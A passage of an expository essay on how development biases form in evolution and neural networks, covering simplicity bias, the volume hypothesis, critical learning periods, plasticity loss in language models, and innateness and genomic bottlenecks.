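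If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. At 30 bits, the limit is about 1 in a billion.

The limit exists because the common outputs of a simple map have short descriptions. Suppose a map produces *x* with a probability of 1 in 1,024. A program could run through every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and assign shorter codes to the more common ones. The code for *x* would need only about 11 bits. If the map is simple, the rest of the program is short too, so *x* cannot be very complex.

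The formula is approximate. No program can calculate *K*(*x*) for every output, so researchers usually estimate it by how far a standard method can compress *x*. This fails for outputs such as the digits of π, which look random but come from a short program. The proof also contains unknown constants that become negligible only for very complex outputs. The formula requires a simple, nonlinear map with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. When Dingle and colleagues tested a map built from a random table of numbers, it strongly favoured some outputs, but not the simple ones.

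The formula also sets no lower limit on probability, so a simple output can be rare. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the upper limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can account for only a limited share of the total probability.

### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

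In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues looked for this bias in living things. They analysed 34,287 protein complexes, which are groups of protein molecules bound together. Among complexes of six molecules, the most common arrangements were highly symmetrical and needed few distinct kinds of contact between molecules.

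Symmetrical complexes might be common because they work better. To test whether symmetry could become common without that advantage, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes built from square tiles, with genomes that determined which edges stuck together. All shapes made of 16 tiles had the same fitness, which was higher than that of any other shape. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes look the same after a quarter turn, yet those 17 made up about 30 percent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Selection for 16-tile shapes therefore doesn't explain why so many were symmetrical.

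The simulation shows that bias in what mutations produce is enough to make symmetry common. It is weaker evidence that this bias made symmetry common in real proteins. Frequency falls with complexity in nearly the same way for real protein complexes as for the tile shapes, but Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that such close agreement with such a simple model is probably partly due to chance.

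They found a similar pattern in RNA, a molecule that folds into different structures. RNA molecules 30 units long can fold in about 3 million ways, but a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603 of these structures. Folding random sequences on a computer predicted fairly well how often each structure appeared in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. They also varied the 156 settings of a model of cell division in yeast. The pattern of activity found in real yeast was both the simplest and the most common that the model produced.

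These examples are mostly molecular. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports the same bias toward simplicity in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a toy model of development. It notes that evidence from real embryos will be harder to obtain. Johnston and colleagues add that their argument may not apply to traits influenced by many genes, which can vary about equally in all directions. Breeders mostly work with such traits, so their success is compatible with a strong bias in how new shapes arise.

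The formula above assumes that the whole genome is random, whereas a real mutation alters an existing organism. In *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced *K*(*x*) with the extra information needed to make the new form from the old one. A complex new form can then still be likely if it closely resembles the old one. They tested the revised formula on five computer models, including one of how seals' teeth develop. Likely changes generally required little extra information, except perhaps in a model of protein folding, but the revised formula rarely passed all three of their accuracy tests.

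### Random networks are biased too

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) applied the same reasoning to neural networks. Their network had seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38). The network can represent almost all of them.

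They set the weights at random up to 10 billion times and recorded which function each network computed. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact, some functions appeared again and again, and all the common ones were simple. Extending the pattern to functions too rare to observe, they estimated that the most likely function is about 10^39 times as probable as the least likely. (They write the formula with +*b* instead of −*b*, which only reverses the sign of the constant.)

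These networks were untrained, so their preference for simple functions came from the architecture. This preference would help training if real problems also have simple solutions. But many other properties of a network might explain why it does well on new data, so researchers needed a way to vary the preference to test whether it matters.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly networks with tanh units prefer simple functions by changing the spread of their initial weights. With a wider spread, random networks compute complex functions more often. The researchers trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than guessing on the rest. When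 the correct function was simple, networks with a strong preference for simplicity did well and those with a weaker preference did much worse. Both kinds did poorly when the correct function was very complex.

Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The preference was still too weak, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8*K*), functions with a complexity of 120 are together about a million times as likely as those with a complexity of 20.

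Larger networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits also got worse at classifying new images when their initial weights were spread more widely. But changing the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts, so these experiments alone can't rule out that the poorer results come from the path training takes.

### Volume or path

Training might find a particular solution because that solution occupies a large volume of weight space, meaning that a large share of the weight settings that fit the data produce it. Almost any search method would then tend to find it. This idea is called the *volume hypothesis*. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines it as the claim that, apart from the loss, relative volume is the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces.

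Gradient descent might also lead to a solution that occupies very little volume. Suppose a network predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct answer of 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. The slope of the loss is always the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. If both start at 0, training ends at (1, 1) and can never reach (5, −3). A random search among weights between −10 and 10 would be equally likely to find either. For new inputs of 1 and 0, the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

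Researchers can compare the explanations by choosing weights at random until a network fits its training data, then testing it on new data. This quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If each answer were a coin toss, a network would get 32 yes-or-no examples right about once in 4 billion attempts. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes opposite conclusions from earlier studies. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, but Peleg and Hein found in 2024, using at most 32 training examples, that randomly chosen networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and estimated volumes with a method from physics. They found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones or better.

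Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied image classifiers in which every weight is either 1 or −1, the smallest with 75,958 weights. Their program changes a few weights at a time and records the network's accuracy on training and test images. It becomes less likely to revisit levels of accuracy it has already reached often, which pushes it towards rare networks. They calculated how many networks have each level of accuracy from the adjustments needed to make the program visit all levels equally often. Some of these calculations took more than three weeks.

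The table gives results for their basic network on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten categories. "Typical fit" means the most common test accuracy among all networks that classify every training image correctly.

| Images | Number for training | Typical fit | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
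| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 points |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 points |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 points |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. With 600 training digits, a typical network that fits them is 65 points better than guessing, and gradient descent adds another 13.5 points. With 30 digits, gradient descent adds more than volume does. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage from gradient descent's path is greatest when data are scarce and generally shrinks as data increase.

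Their conclusion depends partly on how one measures the advantage of gradient descent. A difference in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent accuracy. The ratio of errors grows on digits, where the typical network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the advantage shrinks by either measure. One of their other networks also had a larger difference in percentage points on digits with 600 training images than with 300.

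Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies simplified networks that multiply several weight matrices together. It proves that the hypothesis fails when these networks are wide enough relative to their depth, and holds when they are deep enough relative to their width.

Mingard and colleagues found a closer match between random sampling and training. In their small networks with seven inputs, gradient descent found functions with nearly the same probabilities as random sampling did. Pakman and colleagues object that earlier arguments for such a match relied on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, that do not hold for practical ones. The two groups also have different aims. Mingard and colleagues want to explain why networks with so many weights do well on new data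 at all, and they accept that gradient descent may improve them further. Their account therefore allows for a difference of 13 points, although a difference that large would matter a great deal to an engineer.

Even if volume predicts the result, it does not fully explain the result, because whether a solution does well on new data depends on that data as well as on the network. Pakman and colleagues therefore attribute the large volume of good solutions to the preference for simplicity. That preference helps only when the correct answer is simple.

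### Few prohibitions, strong biases

A linear network cannot compute parity, whatever its weights. Other limits depend on where training starts. Units that start with identical weights stay identical, and the network in the example above cannot reach (5, −3) from (0, 0). Both limits disappear when the weights start at suitable random values.

Training can reach most of the solutions it rarely finds. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary image networks can memorise completely random labels, taking not much longer than they do to learn the correct ones. According to Valle Pérez and colleagues, other researchers used specially chosen extra training data to produce networks with anything from a few percent to nearly 100 percent error on new images. Gradient descent can therefore reach very poor solutions, but it rarely does unless the data push it there. Like breeding experiments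 on butterflies, these experiments change what is rewarded and so reveal which forms are possible.

Development therefore constrains a network's final form mainly by biasing it, which the 1985 definition counts as a constraint. Data can also overcome a bias more easily than a prohibition. A function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs has only a 0.9^64, or about 1 in 850, chance of fitting 64 random training examples. If a network's preference for simplicity halves a function's probability with each extra bit of complexity, those 64 examples can offset an advantage of nearly 10 bits in simplicity for the wrong function over the correct one, and 640 examples can offset about 97 bits.

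This calculation treats training as a random choice among the functions that fit, which is most plausible for small networks. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from further biases that training itself introduces. Those biases could make some solutions easier or harder to reach than their volume suggests.

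## Does early experience fix what a network can later learn?

Early experience may permanently prevent a network from finding some solutions. A critical period is a span of early development in which experience has effects that later experience cannot fully undo. Biologists have found critical periods for vision in kittens and for song learning in birds. It is harder to tell whether networks have them, because a network can stop learning well for more ordinary reasons, such as a learning rate that has fallen almost to zero.

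### One closed eye

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in newborn kittens and reopened it two or three months later. The kittens were nearly blind in that eye. Most cells in a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but in these kittens almost all responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. In 1970 Hubel and Wiesel reported that kittens were most vulnerable from about the fourth to the eighth week, when even three or four days of closure had a marked effect, and that the vulnerability ended at around three months.

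The two eyes compete for territory in the brain. Closing one eye does more harm than closing both, and in 1972 Ray Guillery showed that the closed eye can keep part of its territory if the open eye is damaged in the matching place.

Researchers know some of what opens and closes this period. It opens as inhibitory cells, which reduce the activity of their neighbours, mature. In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues studied mice that lacked an enzyme for making GABA, the chemical these cells release. Closing one eye had little effect on the mice until they received diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's action. Later, a mesh of proteins and sugars forms around many of the inhibitory cells and helps to close the period. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved this mesh in adult rats and found that closing one eye then changed how cortical cells responded, as it does in young rats.

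### Blurred images

Networks have no such chemistry, but Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found that an early lack of detail can harm networks too. They trained an image classifier on small photographs in ten categories. To imitate cataracts, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to sharp images and trained every network for 160 more, however long it had trained on blurred ones.

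If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times as many errors as one trained without blur. Achille and colleagues also varied when a 40-epoch period of blur began. The harm was greatest when it began at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast, and late blur did little or no harm. Kittens with one eye closed for 10 to 12 days show a similar rise and fall in sensitivity.

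The falling learning rate cannot fully explain this harm, which also occurred at a constant rate, although the critical period then lasted longer. When the rate fell by 3 percent per epoch, it was about a twentieth of its initial value after 100 epochs, so a network that first saw sharp images then could make only small corrections. The harm was greater in deeper networks and appeared in several architectures.

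Other early disturbances had different effects:

- Turning the images upside down caused no lasting harm. Upside-down photographs still contain fine detail.
- Shuffling the names of the categories caused none either. A network can correct this by changing its last layer.
- Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur leads a network to learn that images have no fine structure, whereas noise gives it no information about images at all.

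The last result resembles the finding that rearing cats in darkness prolongs their critical period. Early blur may do no harm if it ends in time, and infants' vision is blurred at first.

To see what changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information of the weights, which is high when small changes to a weight greatly alter the network's predictions. For one weight *w* it is

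*F* = average of (slope of log *p*(*y*) with respect to *w*)²

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability the network gives to label *y*. The average is taken over the images and over labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions. The total over all weights rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times.

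The fall in Fisher information is weak evidence that the network had become less able to change, since more confident predictions alone can cause such a fall. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and classifies an image as a cat with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). Its Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99.

In normal training, the middle layers held most of the information. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, the upper layers held more of it, and this hardly changed once the images were sharp. When the blur ended earlier, information shifted back to the middle layers.

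### A race between two pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the same effect in networks whose units cannot fall silent, trained at a constant learning rate. One of their networks has two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. Let *a* and *b* be how much of a mode of strength *s* each pathway has learned. If each pathway has two layers with small, balanced initial weights, the equation for learning a single mode becomes

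τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a* − *b*)

τ d*b*/d*t* = 2*b*(*s* − *a* − *b*)

Both pathways grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio of *a* to *b* stays constant while both are learning. If *s* = 3 and both start at 0.001, each ends at 1.5. If we instead block *b* until time 1τ, *a* reaches about 0.36 by then, or 356 times *b*. After we remove the block, that ratio holds while both grow until they add up to 3, so *b* ends at only about 0.008.

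Blocking *b* after the mode has been learned changes nothing, because no error remains to correct. Blocking both pathways gives neither a lead, which may partly explain why closing both of a kitten's eyes does less harm than closing one. With more than two layers, the larger pathway also grows by a larger percentage, so its lead widens.

Kleinman and colleagues ran simulations with four layers per pathway. When they blocked one pathway early in training, the open pathway learned every mode. A block midway through training affected only the modes the network had not yet learned. They also imitated Guillery's experiment by removing one mode from the open pathway, and the blocked pathway then learned only that mode.

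These networks still produce the right outputs, so they have not lost an ability. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) similarly distinguishes a network that can no longer be trained well from one in which one half compensates for a defect in the other.

Kleinman and colleagues did find a lasting loss of accuracy in another task, filling in a 100 × 100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries. They trained a three-layer network first on a table that combined ten underlying patterns, then on one that combined five. The longer the first stage lasted, the less accurately the network predicted the missing entries of the second table. Training on a simpler table first did not reduce accuracy, and the loss disappeared with 4,000 known entries. Many completed tables fit a small set of known entries, so the network can learn one that retains structure from the first task, but more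 entries rule such tables out.

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods in networks depend mainly on depth and on the data. They show that these effects can arise without any decline in plasticity, the capacity to change. This does not rule out a role for such a decline in animals, where drugs and enzymes can open or reopen the critical period. Both explanations could be right for kittens, since competition between the eyes could determine which one becomes dominant while brain chemistry determines how long the period lasts.

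### A second language

People who start a second language late usually end up less proficient in it. In 1989 Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport tested 46 native speakers of Chinese or Korean who had moved to the United States at different ages. Those who arrived before the age of seven knew English grammar about as well as native speakers, and scores fell as age of arrival rose, up to puberty. In 2018 Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues estimated from the results of about two-thirds of a million people that the ability to learn grammar starts to decline only at about age 17. Motivation and opportunities to practise also change with age, so the decline may not be entirely biological.

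Age has the opposite effect on keeping a first language. Adults who emigrate seldom forget theirs completely. But Christophe Pallier and colleagues found that people who had been adopted from Korea by French families, some as late as age eight, no longer recognised Korean.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether learning alone produces these effects. They trained two kinds of language model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens per language and six passes through each language's data. Some models received both languages from the start, while others received English only after training on the first language had ended.

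The models differed from people in both respects. Models that started English late learned it as well as models trained on it from the start, or slightly better. They also forgot almost all of their first language, unless it stayed in the training data. Training eight times as long on each language did not produce a critical period.

Constantinescu and colleagues then reduced the models' plasticity with a method called elastic weight consolidation. After the first language, they trained the models on

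loss on English + λ × Σ *F*(*w* − *w*₁)²

Here *w*₁ is a weight's value at the end of training on the first language, *F* is its Fisher information and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the weights that matter most for the first language the hardest to change. With it, the models kept much of their first language and learned English less well, as people do. A single drop in plasticity can therefore produce both effects. But the penalty makes some such trade-off almost certain, so the result is weak evidence about how the brain produces them.

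The results count against the claim that any successful learner will develop a critical period. However, Constantinescu and colleagues raised the learning rate again when training on English began. This is standard practice, but it may have made the models artificially plastic. The models were also imperfect learners. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence in about 75 percent of test pairs, compared with 89 percent agreement for people.

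The results may differ from those of the blur experiments because German text does not hide what a model needs for English the way blur hides detail in an image. In one test, even training on Java, a programming language, prepared models for English grammar better than training on most human languages did. Changing the language may therefore be more like turning photographs upside down than blurring them.

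### Training for too long

A network can also lose plasticity through long training, regardless of its early data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy reached 88 percent on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, the networks did little better than a linear network, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

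In related experiments, many units had become almost inactive. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it. Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss of plasticity by continually giving new random weights to a few little-used units. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. A critical period should be harder to prevent than this, and its effects should depend on what the network experienced early on.

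Long initial training can also make a language model perform worse after later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and trained each one further to follow instructions. Before this extra training, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it was 2 to 3 percent worse on several tests. They did not find this decline in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

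Changes of a given size to the weights did more damage in the longer-trained models. Springer and colleagues explain this with a linear network that learns strong modes before weak ones. Learning a mode of strength *s* lowers the loss by *s*². But if random noise of variance γ² is later added to the weights of a network with *d* units per layer, that mode adds about 2*d*γ²*s* to the loss. Learning the mode therefore raises the loss after the noise is added if *s* is below 2*d*γ², and long training eventually reaches modes that weak.

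Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the falling learning rate. As the rate falls, gradient descent becomes stable at more sharply curved minima, so a network can settle where small changes to its weights raise the loss more. They describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones, the opposite of what happens when a critical period closes.

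Experiments with the learning rate schedule support part of this explanation. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights without lowering the learning rate at the end. Before instruction training, these models scored below the best models trained with a falling rate, but afterwards they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. But Springer and colleagues also trained small models whose learning rate always ended at zero, and the ones trained on more data were nonetheless more fragile, which a difference in the final learning rate cannot explain.

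Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, more directly measured the ability to learn something new. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding token embeddings) on eight languages in rotation. At intervals, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, though the changes were small and the larger models first improved for a long time. Three small models also slowed when trained on a mix of all eight languages throughout, so abrupt changes of language were not the cause.

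The learning rate was constant apart from a brief rise at the start of each language, so a falling rate did not cause the decline either. Inactive units did not fully explain it, since the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse while its share of inactive units did not rise.

Doubling a model's size delayed the slowdown by a factor of about 1.8. If this trend held up to 8 billion weights, the slowdown would come after about 10 trillion tokens, fewer than the 15 trillion used to train Llama-3-8B. But that model is about 25 times the size of the largest in the experiment, and several of the smaller models did not fit the trend well.

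Penalties on large weights can also affect later learning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026) reports that models trained with a stronger penalty can adapt better even when they start out worse. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), a penalty applied only in the first tenth of training lowered the final loss by 0.007 to 0.015 compared with the best runs that had no penalty or a constant one. The effect of this early penalty lasted, but it was tiny and beneficial. It would resemble a critical period only if the same penalty also had less effect when applied later.

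### How to tell the causes apart

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give copies of a network the same deficit for the same length of time, early in some runs and late in others, and then train them all on normal data until they stopped improving. They would repeat this with a constant learning rate, and again with inactive units reset when the deficit ended. The possible causes predict different results:

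| Cause of the harm | Deficit comes later | Learning rate is constant | Inactive units are reset | Normal training continues for long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical period | Less harm | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm remains |
| Falling learning rate | More harm | Harm disappears | Harm remains | Harm remains |
| Interference from other data | As much harm or more | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm disappears |
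| Inactive units | As much harm or more | Harm remains | Harm disappears | Harm remains |

Blur is the best candidate for a critical period in an ordinary network, because its effect depends on timing and persists when the learning rate is held constant. Resetting inactive units and training for much longer than 160 epochs would test this further. The blocked pathway resembles the kittens' closed eye even more closely, but it changes which part of the network performs the task without changing what the network can do. The language models' loss of German or Finnish is interference, since keeping the first language in the data prevents it. Dohare and colleagues' results are consistent with inactive units and growing weights as causes, while the fragility of overtrained language models comes at least partly from the learning-rate schedule. The cause of the slower learning of Vietnamese has not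 been established, but the effect builds up with the length of training and is not tied to an early window.

A fairer equivalent of blur for a language model would be text that lacks something the model will need later. For example, researchers could shuffle the words within each sentence for the first part of training and then restore their order.

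## Is a network's architecture its innate endowment?

A young brain already has some organisation when experience begins to act on it, and psychologists and linguists have long disagreed about whether that organisation includes knowledge. Before a network's first training step, engineers likewise choose how its units connect, how to calculate the loss and how training will proceed, and they can also choose the initial weights. The conclusions researchers can draw about children from a network depend on which of these choices they take to represent what a child is born with.

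### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky argued that children know more grammar than they could have learned from what they hear. In his best-known example, English speakers turn "The boy is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. From such sentences, a child could conclude that the first "is" always moves. For "The boy who is smiling is happy", that rule gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so the child has to treat "the boy who is smiling" as one phrase. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to turn sentences like this into questions. The children made many mistakes, but none of them asked a question of the form "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

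Chomsky thought children hardly ever hear the sentences that would rule out the simpler rule. He concluded that something innate leads them to consider only rules about phrases. Empiricists reply that children may hear more of these sentences than he supposed, and that the rest of the language provides indirect evidence. A child who has learned that phrases matter elsewhere in English has reason to expect them to matter in questions too.

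*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes work in which recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule about word order. In later work, networks trained on the same data with a different, more realistic objective learned a rule about phrases instead. A preference for rules about phrases can therefore come from what a network is trained to predict, without built-in grammar.

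### Three kinds of innateness

Elman and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, complained that people often call a behaviour innate as if that explained how it develops. They distinguished three things that genes might set in advance, each of which has an equivalent in a network:

| What is innate | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The detailed pattern of connections between cortical neurons | Preset weights |
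| Architecture | Types of neuron, layers within a region, pathways between regions | Types of unit, connections within and between layers |
| Timing | When each region develops | The training schedule, such as when the learning rate falls or new data arrive |

Innate representations are the strongest of the three, because Elman and colleagues define knowledge as the representations that support behaviour. Two decades of research on how vertebrate brains develop led them to think that genes rarely, if ever, specify representations in the cortex. For example, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and cells there came to respond to visual features.

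Elman and colleagues rejected the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and pointed out that every network has built-in constraints. They described a model of how chicks become attached to the first suitable object they see. The model combines a crude bias that directs the chick's attention with a general learning system. Neither part contains knowledge of the mother hen, but together they reliably produce it. Similarly, the fact that only humans have language doesn't mean they have a learning mechanism that works only for language.

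Under this scheme, a network with random initial weights has an innate architecture and innate timing, but no innate representations. The training objective is harder to classify, although it can determine which rule a network learns.

Architecture is also hard to separate from representation. Removing a connection has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero, so a sufficiently detailed wiring diagram can contain knowledge.

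### More connections than the genome can list

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that animals learn fast because they are born with highly structured brains. *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes, for example, that newly hatched turtles head for the sea. But a mammal's genome is far too small to specify every connection in its brain.

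In a later paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and his colleagues compare how much information a genome can hold with how much is needed to list a brain's connections. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, and a table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect needs only about 90,000. The human genome holds roughly a billion bits, but the cortex has about 10 billion neurons. Identifying one of them takes about 33 bits, and each connects to thousands of others, so a full list needs at least 10^15 bits, up to a million times more than the genome can hold.

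The genome must therefore contain compressed rules for wiring the brain. A short rule can set a huge number of connections precisely, provided that they follow a pattern. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size. The size of the genome limits how irregular innate wiring can be, but it still allows that wiring to be detailed, so it does not by itself support Elman and colleagues' view that detailed representations are not innate.

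Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compressed rules could produce a network that works before it learns anything. They gave every unit in a network a binary label and trained a much smaller "genomic" network to take the labels of two units and output the weight between them. They then repeated three steps:

1. Train the full network briefly on its task.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights.
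3. Replace the full network's weights with the genomic network's approximation.

For handwritten digits, they repeated the cycle 500 times. The genomic network cannot store every weight, so it has to find regularities. In the table, "before learning" means the accuracy of a network whose weights came straight from the genomic network. Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy.

| Task | Weights and biases in full network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after ordinary training |
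|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold started out performing almost as well as a network does after ordinary training. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance, so performance depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their overall spread.

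The generated weights are innate representations by Elman and colleagues' definition, although they come from a compact rule. The experiment therefore shows that a small genome does not rule out innate knowledge, but not that the cortex has any. The experiment also compressed the weights far less than a human genome would require, though Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the size of the smallest usable genomic network grows only logarithmically with the number of neurons.

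The results are less favourable to Zador's claim that innate structure speeds up learning. On photographs, the generated network started ahead but then followed the same learning curve as a network with random weights. A network generated for digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. More general features did transfer. In one test, the researchers used photographs to set only the first layer of a network, which then learned to read house numbers. The network reached 50 percent accuracy in about 3.2 epochs when that layer's weights were generated and 4.8 when they were copied directly.

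Compression may help by favouring simple wiring. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that generated weights kept a simple structure in every module of a network, while directly trained weights became more complex in the modules for the newest tasks.

The method is unrealistic in an important way, because the weights a network learns feed back into the genome, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that natural selection could produce a similar result through the Baldwin effect, in which animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly have an advantage, and over many generations the behaviour becomes innate.

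### What architecture provides without training

Convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, have a wiring rule of the kind Zador describes. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and all the units in a group share the same weights. Connecting every pixel of a 32 × 32 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes more than a million weights, but a shared 3 × 3 detector needs nine. Because the weights are shared, the network responds to an edge in the same way wherever it appears, even if the weights are random.

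Architecture may account for some of the resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex. In 2025 Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner used untrained networks to predict how the visual cortex of monkeys and humans responds to images. Convolutional networks predicted the responses much better when they had very many types of detector and pooled information across space. Similar changes to other architectures made little difference. But the researchers used recorded brain activity to fit the mapping from network to brain, so an untrained network may contain useful features without being able to use them to recognise anything.

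In 2019, Adam Gaier and David Ha searched for architectures that could perform a task with no individually trained weights. They gave all of a candidate's connections the same weight and tested it at several values of that weight. One of the resulting networks classified about 92 percent of handwritten digits correctly with a single well-chosen weight, roughly as many as a trained linear classifier. The search had built information about digits into the network's architecture, as evolution might build information into a genome over generations. "Architecture" can therefore mean a general design, as in most convolutional networks, or a wiring diagram selected for one task.

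### Building a bias into the starting weights

Researchers can also give a network a bias by training it on something else first. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) started with a Bayesian model biased toward simple grammars. They aimed to transfer this bias to an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network.

McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning. The program draws an artificial language from the Bayesian model, trains a copy of the network on a few strings, and measures the copy's loss on strings it has not seen. It then adjusts the original network's initial weights so that a copy would do better after the same training. After 25,000 rounds, the initial weights are a good starting point for learning many such languages. They report that the network then learned new formal patterns from a few examples, and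 that after training on English it handled recursion and priming better than a standard network.

In a *Comment* on McCoy and Griffiths (2025), Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the network acquired a prior. They argue that a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas this network only starts with good initial weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on each new language for only 6 to 15 epochs. When Well and colleagues trained it for 55 epochs, its loss on the training strings fell while its loss on new strings gradually rose.

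They also tested whether the network had learned to count. In one of the languages, each string is some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as "aabb". After training on 1,000 examples with up to 16 *a*s, the network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's test, which uses only the 25 most common strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 *a*s, whereas a learner with the right rule would do so for any number.

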